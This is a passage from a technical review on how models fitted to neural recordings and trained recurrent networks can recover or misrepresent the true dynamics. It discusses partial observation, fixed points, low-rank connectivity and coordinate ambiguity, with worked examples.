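### Spurious attractors in partly observed circuits

Zang and colleagues knew which current or voltage they had applied and recorded the whole cell's response. In a brain area, most of the neurons are usually missing from the recording. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), studied what this does to the fitted dynamics, using networks of the form

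τ dz/dt = −z + Wz + input

A pattern of activity that is an eigenvector of W with a real eigenvalue λ below 1 decays with time constant τ/(1 − λ). A network can therefore store an input by having an eigenvalue close to 1, which makes it an approximate line attractor. It can also store the input by passing it along a chain of units, whose eigenvalues are all zero. The memory then lasts only because the signal takes time to reach the end of the chain.

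Qian and colleagues built one network of each kind to add up an input over time, then fitted a linear state-space model with five hidden variables to 5 per cent of the neurons in each. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both looked like line attractors. In each model, the slowest time constant was more than 64 times the next one, although the chain has no slow pattern.

The chain's memory comes from its many units. A model with five hidden variables cannot contain a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only with a large eigenvalue.

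Suppose an observer sees only the last unit of a chain of two, and both units receive independent noise of equal strength, scaled so that the first unit has a variance of 1. The covariance between the units is then 0.5, and the variance of the last unit is 1.5. A one-unit model can only account for the incoming signal through the last unit's own past. With unlimited data, it estimates a self-connection of 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, although the true value is zero. The estimated time constant is therefore 1.5τ instead of τ. For a chain of 100 units, the estimate is about 11τ.

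Qian and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the number of observed units at the end of the chain stays fixed while the chain grows, the fitted model has the right connections between those units. But it wrongly gives the unit whose input comes from outside the recording a self-connection close to 1. A longer recording does not remove this error.

The method recovers a true line attractor, even from 5 per cent of the neurons. More generally, it does not overestimate time constants if W is normal, meaning that its patterns of activity are perpendicular and do not feed into one another. But a fitted line attractor could come from either a normal or a non-normal network.

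Low-rank networks can also be mistaken for systems with different dynamics. When only 5 per cent of the units were observed, a rank-2 network without slow patterns looked like a line attractor, and a rank-3 network looked like a plane of nearly stable states. The successful oscillation tests by Pals and colleagues do not address partial observation, because the student received an output from every unit.

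With tanh units, the overestimated eigenvalues can exceed 1, which makes the resting state unstable. The fitted networks then had stable fixed points or repeating cycles that the true network lacked. Qian and colleagues found mismatched attractors with all four fitting methods they tried on such networks, and the mismatch persisted when the fitted network had extra hidden units to represent the missing neurons.

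Choosing the smallest model that explains the data makes the error more likely. For both memory networks, the usual threshold on explained variance would select at most two hidden variables, far too few to represent the chain.

### False connections in strongly recurrent networks

Recording every neuron does not guarantee that the inferred connections are right. Das and Fiete (2020) simulated networks with the same pattern of connections but different overall strengths, and applied several methods that infer connections from activity. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) reports that strong recurrence produced correlations between neurons with no direct connection. The methods inferred connections between these neurons, even with unlimited data from every cell.

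An inference method should be able to attribute such correlations to the neurons' shared inputs, but it fails when its model of the neurons differs from the true one. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) calls this mismatch inevitable in the real world. The fully observed simulations in the previous section mostly gave the student the teacher's equations, so they could not reveal this kind of error.

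*Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (Fiete Lab, 2020) proposes pushing the network far from its usual activity with a simple suppressive input. Measurements taken afterward could reduce the bias. Das and Fiete suggest that with enough such data, even simple correlations could give better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity.

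### Architectures that invent dynamics

The form of the fitted model also affects which dynamics it learns. Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, simulated spikes from ten neurons whose firing rates followed the Arneodo system, a mildly chaotic system with three variables. They fitted one model with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, and another with a neural ordinary differential equation. In the second model, a separate network f calculates the change in the state. With discrete time steps of size Δ, the rule is

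zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + Δ f(zₜ₋₁)

The GRU needed ten hidden variables to reconstruct the firing rates as well as the differential equation did with three. Larger GRUs fitted well but added activity that the true system did not have. Versteeg and colleagues measured this with State R², the share of variance in the inferred states that an affine function of the true states explains. The three-variable differential equation scored 0.94, while the best GRU scored 0.69 with 50 hidden variables. The large GRUs had counterparts to the true fixed points, but activity decayed towards them along many extra directions.

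Two features of the differential equation explained most of the difference. It adds a change to the previous state instead of computing the next state from scratch, and its f can be large even when the state has few variables. Removing either feature made the fit much worse. A PLRNN partly has the first feature, because its matrix A carries each unit's state forward. It lacks the second, because each hidden unit adds only one threshold, which is why the PLRNNs fitted to the Lorenz system needed extra units.

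The choice of observation map can also lead to spurious dynamics. In *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023) kept the differential equation the same and compared three observation maps on firing rates that depended nonlinearly on the state. With the correct three hidden variables, State R² was 0.70 for a linear map, 0.89 for an ordinary neural network and 0.93 for a network designed to be approximately injective. With more than three variables, the ordinary network's score fell quickly, while the approximately injective network's score stayed high.

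A map that is not injective lets some hidden variables change without any direct effect on the predicted firing rates. In a separate test with ten hidden variables and a linear map, about six had no direct effect. They could still influence the other four, so training could use them freely to improve the fit. With an injective map, every hidden variable affects the predictions directly and can be checked against the data. Injectivity was also one of the conditions in the identifiability theorem of Tolle and colleagues.

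### Networks trained on tasks as ground truth

Unlike the Arneodo and Lorenz systems, networks trained on tasks receive external inputs. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the toolkit mentioned earlier. The toolkit now includes networks trained on five tasks. The simplest network stores the sign of the latest pulse on each of three channels, and its eight stable fixed points lie at the corners of a cube. In the task closest to a real experiment, a network controls a simulated arm, so its outputs affect its own later inputs.

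Versteeg and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can fail. It can miss part of the true activity, add activity that isn't there, or attribute the circuit's own dynamics to an external input. For example, a model of a one-bit memory could infer a constant input that holds the state in place, instead of learning two stable states. Its hidden states and predictions could be perfect even though it had learned nothing about the memory mechanism. To detect this, the toolkit also compares the inferred inputs with the true ones.

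### What each check catches and misses

| Check | Catches | Misses | Needs the true system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction accuracy | Activity that the model fails to capture | Invented variables, a poor transition rule | No |
| Rollout accuracy | A transition rule that predicts badly in the tested conditions | Different mechanisms with the same trajectories | No |
| State agreement after alignment | Missing or invented variables, depending on the direction of the regression | Wrong rates of change, agreement created by the alignment | Yes |
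| Agreement of vector fields | Wrong rates of change at the tested states | Errors in places that the data never reach | Yes |
| Fixed points and Jacobian eigenvalues | Wrong stability, wrong memory time near a fixed point | Errors far from the fixed points | Yes |
| Dynamical similarity analysis | Different changes over time despite similar-looking activity | Differences that do not affect the compared activity | No |

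Models with invented variables often reconstruct new data better than models without them, so choosing the model with the best reconstruction can favor the wrong dynamics. Rollouts are a stricter test, as the linear model of the memory network showed, but they depend on knowing the inputs. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) gives an extreme example from a simulated zebrafish circuit that was kept active by sensory input. Run without that input, the true equations predicted a return to rest, so their prediction error was larger than that of a baseline that assumed constant activity.

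Checking whether a model's states match the true states takes two regressions, one in each direction. State R² measures how well the true states predict the model's states. Suppose the true system has two independent variables of equal variance. A model that has only a copy of the first gets a State R² of 1, but predicting the true states from its states gives an R² of only 0.5. A model that has both variables and an invented third one of equal variance gets a State R² of 0.67, but predicting the true states from its states gives 1. Zang and colleagues used only the second regression, predicting the gates from the model's states.

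Comparing vector fields requires choosing an alignment, and a poor one can make good dynamics look bad. Jacobian eigenvalues avoid this problem because an invertible change of coordinates does not affect them. They are also more informative than the positions of fixed points alone. In the 2023 study by Versteeg and colleagues, models with a linear observation map placed all three fixed points of the Arneodo system about correctly but missed the rotation around the central one.

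Dynamical similarity analysis compares two systems through their time series. It combines each observation with several earlier ones and fits a linear rule for how these combined observations change. If the two rules are A₁ and A₂, the distance between the systems is the smallest value of

‖A₁ − C A₂ Cᵀ‖

over all rotations and reflections C. Unlike a comparison of shapes, this takes account of the order in which the states occur. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) applies it to trained networks, and an analyst could also use it to compare a brain recording with a model's free run. However, Qian and colleagues found that combining successive observations did not seem to distinguish their line attractor from their chain. Dynamical similarity analysis could therefore have the same difficulty.

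### Missing data, model class or optimiser

Accurate predictions can guarantee accurate states if they cover a wide enough range of measurements. In *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) define a state by the responses it would give to every possible measurement. They prove that the error in the recovered state is at most the largest difference between any two states whose predicted measurements differ by at most twice the prediction error. If all the predicted measurements depend on only one variable, even perfect prediction leaves the others undetermined. More varied measurements tighten the bound. The theorem covers only the states, so it does not rule out the failure Zang and colleagues found in the dynamics.

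Missing data explain why no model could find some fixed points. In the 2022 tests, every model missed a fixed point of the Rössler system, another chaotic system, because none of the recorded trajectories came near it. Unrecorded neurons explain the false line attractors. According to *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), very sparse recordings can give large errors in the hidden variables even if the analyst already knows the equations. Missing inputs can also produce wrong dynamics. Zang and colleagues trained one type of model with and without the applied current or voltage as an input. Both versions recovered the gates about equally well, but when the experimenter controlled the voltage, only the version with the input predicted rates of change better than guessing the average.

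The model class causes the error when another model does better on the same data, as in the comparisons of transition rules and observation maps. It also caused the false connections that Das and Fiete found with unlimited data. In the chain example, missing neurons and the model class both contribute to the error, because a model with enough hidden variables could represent the unobserved part of the chain.

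The optimiser can't explain the chain result, since the exact solution with unlimited data has the same error. It does matter for PLRNNs, because Koppe and colleagues improved their results through staged training with the same model and data. The cause of the Hodgkin–Huxley failure is less clear. Shorter time steps improved the predictions and the estimated gates, but the estimated rates of change remained poor.

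When the true network belongs to the fitted class, a simulation can help separate these causes. The analyst fits the model once from random parameters and once from the true ones. If the second fit keeps the right dynamics and has a clearly higher likelihood, the optimiser missed a better solution in the first fit. If a fit with the wrong dynamics has an equal or higher likelihood, better optimisation won't help, and the analyst needs more informative data or stronger assumptions.

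## What estimated dynamics explain about recordings and trained networks

When researchers fit a network to a brain recording, they have no true network to compare it with. They can still ask whether a finding would look different in other coordinates, and whether something other than the brain's own dynamics could have produced it. For a trained artificial network, they can also check the finding against its weights.

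### Slow dynamics in rat prefrontal cortex

Durstewitz fitted PLRNNs to 14 trials of simultaneous recordings from 19 neurons in the rat anterior cingulate cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. The rat had to alternate between a left and a right lever, remembering its last choice over a delay of at least 10 seconds. Durstewitz smoothed the spikes and divided time into bins of 500 milliseconds, so a 10-second delay is 20 steps long. Inputs to three of the hidden units marked the left cue, the right cue and the response.

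When Durstewitz inferred the states from a left-out trial, linear models reproduced that trial about as well as PLRNNs with up to five hidden units, and better than PLRNNs with more units. But the PLRNNs were better at predicting one or three steps ahead, and their advantage grew with the number of steps. He takes this as evidence of nonlinear dynamics in the recording.

In a model with ten hidden units, the activity of many units differed between left and right trials throughout the delay. The hidden state therefore carried a memory of the choice, whatever coordinates are used to describe it. To find out how the model held this memory, Durstewitz ran EM from 400 starting points and calculated the fixed points of each fit. Only 10 of the 400 fits had several stable states. The largest eigenvalues clustered around 1, although their starting values ranged from 0 to 3. He suggests that the cortex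 may hold the memory in slowly changing activity and may not need several stable states.

A linear change of coordinates can't undermine this interpretation, because it preserves the eigenvalues and the number of stable states. However, small differences in eigenvalues matter. After 20 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.95 leaves 36 per cent of a disturbance, while 0.9 leaves only 12 per cent. Eigenvalues also depend on the bin width. With 100-millisecond bins they seemed to move even closer to 1, as we would expect if the rate of decay were unchanged, because 0.95 per 500 milliseconds is about 0.99 per 100 milliseconds. A decay time in seconds would be easier to compare between studies.

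A bigger problem is that 19 neurons are a tiny share of the area. Qian and colleagues showed that a small model fitted to a few neurons can have an eigenvalue near 1 even if the circuit is a chain with no slow pattern. Smoothing the spikes, which makes neighbouring bins more alike, also pushes the eigenvalue towards 1, as does any gradual drift in firing, whether or not it is related to the memory. The 2.5 per cent figure is not the probability that the cortex has several stable states, because all 400 fits used the same 14 trials and some probably ended at poor local maxima. Durstewitz presents the analysis as an illustration of the method, not as a detailed study of working memory.

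Durstewitz's model closely reproduced how some neurons' firing varied from trial to trial, but captured only the average course of others. This finding doesn't involve the hidden coordinates. Durstewitz suggests that shared dynamics may drive the variation in the well-predicted neurons and that the unpredicted variation may be noise. He adds that local maxima or overfitting could also explain the difference.

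### Cycles in human fMRI

Koppe and colleagues used fMRI recordings of 26 people who repeatedly performed three tasks. Two tasks required remembering the previous stimulus, and the third required only a reaction to the current one. For each person, the researchers took the main signal from each of 10 bilateral brain regions and fitted models with one to ten hidden units. They fitted every model twice, once with information about the stimuli and once without.

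Linear models predicted the signals well for about three steps, after which their errors rose sharply. When run freely, the linear models usually settled at a fixed point, while many of the PLRNNs kept oscillating, as the real signals did. One person's PLRNN had three stable cycles, another's had two stable cycles and a chaotic attractor, and a third had a stable cycle and a stable fixed point.

The number and periods of these cycles are the same in any linear coordinates, but they may reflect the experiment's schedule rather than the brain's own dynamics. Each task block lasted 36 seconds and was followed by 36 seconds of rest, so a block began every 72 seconds and the sequence of three tasks repeated every 216 seconds. The PLRNNs' oscillations had strong components at exactly these periods, even in models that received no stimulus information. Koppe and colleagues conclude that the models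 captured the periodic design of the experiment. But the experimenters set that schedule, and there is no reason to expect a person's brain to keep a 216-second cycle after the tasks stop. A model without inputs has to generate the rhythm itself, so the effects of inputs appear as internal dynamics, a confusion that Versteeg and colleagues warn about.

A classifier could identify the current task better than chance from the states of a freely running PLRNN, even when the model had no stimulus information. It did little better than chance with states from linear models. Koppe and colleagues see the PLRNN result as a sign that different cognitive processes occupy different regions of the state space. However, a cycle that keeps time with a repeating schedule would also be enough to identify the task.

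Koppe and colleagues also compared the number of stable states and cycles with the number of unstable fixed points. In people who did better on one of the memory tasks, the unstable points outnumbered the stable states and cycles by a wider margin (p = 0.031). This is weak evidence, since it comes from 26 people and depends on counting attractors in models fitted to short time series. In simulations, the same algorithm found a stable cycle in only about half of its fits to a system that had one. They caution that many people scored near the maximum on the other tasks and that the analysis left out unstable cycles.

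### EEG, hippocampus and motor cortex

Pals and colleagues fitted low-rank networks with process noise to several public recordings:

| Recording | Data | Hidden variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human EEG | 64 channels, one minute at 160 samples per second | 3 | Generated signals about as realistic as those of a deterministic model with 16 variables |
| Rat hippocampus, search for food and water | Spikes over about 850 seconds | 3 | Oscillation at the frequency of the local field potential |
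| Rat hippocampus, linear track | Spikes during running | 4 | Hidden states predict position (R² of 0.79) |
| Macaque motor and premotor cortex | Spikes during straight reaches | 5 | Model predicts reach velocity (R² of 0.90) |

The EEG comparison shows that the number of hidden variables depends on both the brain and whether the model includes process noise. An invertible change of coordinates does not alter this number. The 16-variable model, which Hess and colleagues trained with generalised teacher forcing, has to produce all of the signal's irregularity through deterministic rules. With process noise, three variables were enough. Pals and colleagues suspect that simple dynamics with noise explain the data at least as well as complicated deterministic chaos. No change of coordinates can convert one explanation into the other, and the accuracy of the generated signals does not show which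 is correct.

The hippocampal result has better support because it agrees with a separate measurement, the local field potential. This is a slow electrical signal from the tissue around the electrodes, and it oscillates 5 to 10 times per second in running rats. The network received only spikes, but when it ran freely, its hidden variables oscillated at the same frequency. The states inferred from the spikes also kept a consistent phase relationship with the field potential. A related method with deterministic transitions did not reproduce this correspondence. The rhythm could still reach the hippocampus from another brain area, in which case the model would reproduce its frequency but not its source.

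For the reaching data, the model received the target's position as an input. It then generated activity for directions missing from the recording, and the movements decoded from this activity looked realistic. Before each movement, the hidden states were arranged similarly to the targets on the screen. A linear change could stretch or tilt this arrangement, so its distances mean little, but targets along a straight line would stay on one.

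### Finding every fixed point

If a fitted model seems to have one stable state, an analyst needs to know that the search didn't miss another. Low rank makes a complete search feasible because the hidden variables can reach only some of the linear regions.

Take a rank-1 network with two units, one hidden variable and the rule

zₜ = 0.5 zₜ₋₁ + 1.5 max(0, zₜ₋₁ − 1) − 1.5 max(0, zₜ₋₁ − 3)

Two units have four combinations of active and silent, but the second can't be active while the first is silent, because z would have to be above 3 and below 1. The other three combinations each give one equation:

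- Below 1, z = 0.5z, so the fixed point is 0. The slope is 0.5 and the point is stable.
- Between 1 and 3, z = 2z − 1.5, so the fixed point is 1.5. The slope is 2 and the point is unstable.
- Above 3, z = 0.5z + 3, so the fixed point is 6, which is stable.

Each solution lies in the region that produced it, so all three are real fixed points and the network is a one-bit memory.

With more hidden variables, each unit's threshold divides the space with a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Pals and colleagues use Zaslavsky's theorem on such divisions to show that n units with one threshold each create at most

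1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, r)

regions in r dimensions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. For a fixed rank r this grows as nʳ, so the cost is polynomial in the number of units instead of exponential. Each region requires solving only r equations.

The method is practical mainly at very low rank. With 100 units, the number of regions grows from about 5,000 at rank 2 to 79 million at rank 5 and 10¹⁵ at rank 12. On Pals and colleagues' network for remembering angles, an approximate search using the same number of matrix inversions usually missed some of the 17 fixed points. The approximate search can be faster for some networks, and restricting it to the reachable regions can speed it up.

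### Fixed points of trained networks

Most trained networks don't have piecewise-linear units, so an analyst who has the weights must search for fixed points numerically. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the black box*, introduced the standard method. With the input held constant, it starts from states that the network visits during the task and minimises

‖F(z) − z‖²

by gradient descent. A value of zero indicates a fixed point. Small values indicate slow points, where the state hardly moves. The analyst then replaces the network near each point by a linear system with the Jacobian as its matrix. Sussillo and Barak used this to explain three trained networks: a three-bit memory, a generator of sine waves whose frequency depends on the input, and a network that averages its last two inputs.

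Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, describe drawbacks of linearizing a network around its fixed points. The method doesn't determine which fixed point to use for a state between several. Errors also build up when the linear systems run for many steps, so earlier studies often predicted only one step at a time. The mathematical justification fails for eigenvalues with absolute value exactly 1. For example, the update rules z − z³ and z + z³ both have slope 1 at zero, but small disturbances shrink under the first and grow under the second. Networks with long memories have eigenvalues close to this limit, although Smith and colleagues note that this hasn't caused major problems in practice.

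Their alternative trains the network together with a linear approximation of it. A second network E takes the current state a and chooses a point e = E(aₜ₋₁) to linearise around. Without inputs, the approximation is

aₜ = e + J(e) (aₜ₋₁ − e)

where J is the Jacobian of the original network. The training penalises any distance between e and a true fixed point, and between a and the original network's state. On a three-bit memory task with 100 units, the approximation could run through whole trials. Even so, its error was much smaller than that of the standard method predicting one step at a time.

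However, the joint training changed the network it was meant to explain. The jointly trained memory network had eight fixed points with some eigenvalues very close to 1, and this arrangement differed from that of an ordinary network trained on the same task. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the ordinary network's weights, its fixed points changed too. In their other two tests, joint training made little difference.

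One of these tests used recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements under 108 conditions. Smith and colleagues placed their method inside a sequential autoencoder, a model that infers hidden dynamics from spikes. The resulting linear system was the same at every time step of every trial, which suggests that one linear rule is enough to describe the reaches, with different starting states for different movements. An independent analysis of the rotations in the model's states found frequencies similar to those of the linear system. Changing the linear coordinates would not alter these frequencies or the number of linear systems needed.

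The other test was a task in which a context cue determines whether the network should add up evidence about motion or colour. In each context the network had a line attractor, and only the relevant input moved the state along it. Smith and colleagues explain this with ℓ, the left eigenvector of the Jacobian for the slow direction. The dot product of ℓ and an input's weight vector c is the amount of that input that the attractor stores.

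This explanation still holds under a change of coordinates V, because c becomes Vc and ℓᵀ becomes ℓᵀV⁻¹, which leaves their product the same. In the earlier two-unit example with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 1 for cue 1, which lies entirely along the slow direction, and 0 for cue 2, which has no component along it. After the change, ℓ is (1, −1) and the cue vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the products are still 1 and 0. But the angle between the second cue and the slow direction falls from 90 to 45 degrees. An analyst who looked only at that angle would wrongly conclude that the network partly stores the irrelevant cue.

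### Kick neurons

Explanations that name individual units are more vulnerable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which jump randomly between a few discrete states and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. The main networks had 150 threshold-linear units and received random Gaussian input at every step.

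Without input, each network settled at a single fixed point, although we might expect one stable fixed point for each discrete state. The random input pushed the network away from this point and kept it moving around a closed orbit. In the network that imitated a two-state model, the orbit had two slow regions, each favouring a different output symbol, with fast transitions between them.

Six of this network's units, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons, start the transitions. They form two groups of three, one for each direction of transition. The units in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group. They are far below threshold in the slow regions, reach it near the exit and become active during the transition. Two larger populations accumulate the random input and drive the kick neurons. When Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons, the network stayed in one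 slow region. When they doubled the kick neurons' activity, the state overshot the other region. The network kept switching when, as a control, they manipulated neurons outside the accumulating populations.

Estimation from the outputs would not find this mechanism. The network imitates the statistics of a hidden Markov model, so an observer who sees only the symbols has little reason to prefer either explanation. An observer who sees linear mixtures of all 150 units could find the orbit, the slow regions and the fast transitions, but not the six kick neurons.

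Suppose a kick neuron has an activity of 1 and another unit has 0. After a 45-degree rotation, setting the first new coordinate to zero changes the kick neuron's activity to 0.5 and the other unit's to −0.5, which is impossible for a threshold-linear unit. The experiment that revealed the mechanism therefore has no simple equivalent in the mixed coordinates. A complete model with threshold-linear units would rule out such mixing, but 150 units are far more than researchers have usually fitted with EM.

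The example also affects how we should read the rat recordings, because a network with only one stable fixed point can still switch between what look like discrete states if noise drives it. Torre and colleagues could therefore learn little from fixed points alone. An observer who doesn't know the random input would see it as process noise, and a fitted model without process noise would need another source for the switching.

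### Weak connections with large effects

A model with a few hidden variables may also leave out something the network needs. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to move along a track and stop in a reward zone. On half the trials nothing marked the zone, so the network had to estimate its position by integrating its speed over time.

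Hawes and Nolan split the trained weight matrix into rank-one parts, or modes, and ordered them by strength. The two strongest modes carried the network's estimate of its position. With the five strongest modes, the network obtained more than 75 per cent of the rewards at familiar speeds, but it needed at least 224 to obtain more than 99 per cent. At speeds outside the training range, the network needed more than 128 modes to stop accurately.

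The weak modes correct errors. After a sudden change of speed, the position estimate in the first two modes was wrong for one step, and the full network corrected it on the next. With only two modes, the estimate did not recover. Activity that explains little variance can matter for the same reason. The sixth principal component accounted for 4.1 per cent of the variance, but holding it constant cut performance on unmarked trials by 93 per cent.

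Deleting modes from a trained network is a harsher test than fitting a new low-rank network, which might use its few modes better. Still, the result suggests a risk in choosing models by how much variance they explain. A fit with two hidden variables could describe the position estimate well but miss the correction, particularly if the recording contained only familiar speeds. An analyst working in fitted coordinates also can't tell which modes are weak, because changing W to VWV⁻¹ preserves the rank but not the strengths of the modes.

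### Connections that do not affect the output

Some features of the weights have no effect on what a network currently does. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, calculate which ones in a linear network with input weights m, recurrent weights uvᵀ and output weights r. If the network starts at rest, its activity is κ₁m + κ₂u, and for an input s

dκ₁/dt = −κ₁ + s

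dκ₂/dt = −κ₂ + (v·m) κ₁ + (v·u) κ₂

output = (r·m) κ₁ + (r·u) κ₂

where the dot stands for the average product over all units. However many units there are, only four numbers determine the output: v·m, v·u, r·m and r·u. The products m·u and r·v and the lengths of the four vectors have no effect on it.

These six quantities do affect learning. Consider a single unit with input weight m and output weight r, whose output for an input s is rms. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 0.5 and 2. Gradient descent changes the product rm at a rate proportional to m² + r², which is 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second, so the second network initially learns about twice as fast.

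Ger and Barak built two larger networks that had the same four visible numbers but differed in some of the others. Their outputs were identical, and adding noise to the input didn't make them differ. When both networks began to learn a new task, their outputs diverged, and only one of them went through a plateau.

The hidden variables κ₁ and κ₂ were also identical before learning. A recording of every unit could still reveal some of the differences, because the lengths of m and u and the angle between them determine how the activity spreads over the units. Such a recording would not reveal the length of r.

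Nonlinear units make more of the structure visible in the output. In the nonlinear networks that Ger and Barak analyse, larger activity reduces the units' average response to further input, so m·u and the lengths of m and u affect the output. The remaining three quantities are still invisible, but they can store a record of earlier training. Ger and Barak trained each of 20 simulated networks on one of two tasks, then trained all of them on a third. After they added a little noise to the measured quantities, a classifier could identify a network's first task only from the invisible ones.

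They propose using learning to probe circuits in the brain. This would be difficult because the observer would need to know the brain's learning rule, and the theory assumes gradient descent. The theory for nonlinear networks also requires many units with approximately Gaussian weights, and the analysis focuses on rank-1 recurrent weights. An artificial network is easier to test because its owner can copy it and continue training the copy.

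### Recurrent language models

Recurrent language models are much larger, but anyone with their weights already has the transition rule. *DREAMSTATE* (2026) studies RWKV-7, which carries a state matrix from one token to the next. Within a layer, the update multiplies the old matrix by another that depends on the current input, then adds new information. For a given sequence of layer inputs, the rule is linear in the state but changes at every token, so no single set of eigenvalues describes it. *DREAMSTATE* uses diffusion models, which learn to generate realistic samples, to model the states that occur and to generate parameters for the update, rather than to infer hidden states from noisy outputs.

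Fixed points are easier to apply to looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before they answer. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats each pass as one step of a dynamical system with a constant input. At a stable fixed point, further passes leave the state unchanged, which the paper interprets as the end of reasoning. Without a stable fixed point, extra passes may make the state oscillate or diverge.

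For a language model, a fitted state-space model would be useful mainly as a compact summary, like Langdon and Engel's eight-node circuit. Success on small networks is little evidence that this would work.

### Does the ambiguity matter?

Researchers who reconstruct dynamical systems usually see the choice of coordinates as a minor issue. Koppe and colleagues argue that even the form of the equations may be largely irrelevant if the model can approximate the dynamics, and note that a PLRNN can reproduce the Lorenz attractor with very different equations. In *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026) treat two systems as equivalent if they differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift of coordinates. They simplify a forecasting model by requiring it to behave equivalently after every such change, which leaves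 only two free parameters. The linear ambiguity also allows stretching, but stretching preserves fixed points and eigenvalues too.

*Using an ordinary differential equation model to separate rest and task signals* objects that PLRNNs get different coefficients each time they are fitted to the same fMRI dataset. This is a serious problem for the paper's aim of comparing a model of the resting brain with a model of the brain during a task.

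People who study circuits have a similar objection. The claim that three kick neurons excite one another has no meaning in coordinates that mix units. Hawes and Nolan could shift where their network stopped by manipulating fewer than 2 per cent of its neurons when they chose neurons by their effect on behaviour, but they needed larger groups when they chose neurons by their contribution to the main components of the activity. They conclude that explanations based only on these components are incomplete.

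The ambiguity therefore matters little for questions about stability, memory time or the number of attractors, but it is serious for questions about which units or connections are responsible. It is also serious for questions about learning, even those that concern only behaviour, because in Ger and Barak's theory two networks that start with the same dynamics can behave differently after the same training.

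Fitted coefficients can change between runs for two reasons. If two runs reach the same likelihood and have the same fixed points and eigenvalues, they may differ only in their coordinates. An analyst can then compare rest and task using the fixed points and eigenvalues, or fit both datasets with the same observation map so that the two models share axes. If the eigenvalues also differ, the runs have found different dynamics, and the results are unreliable even for someone who isn't studying the circuit.
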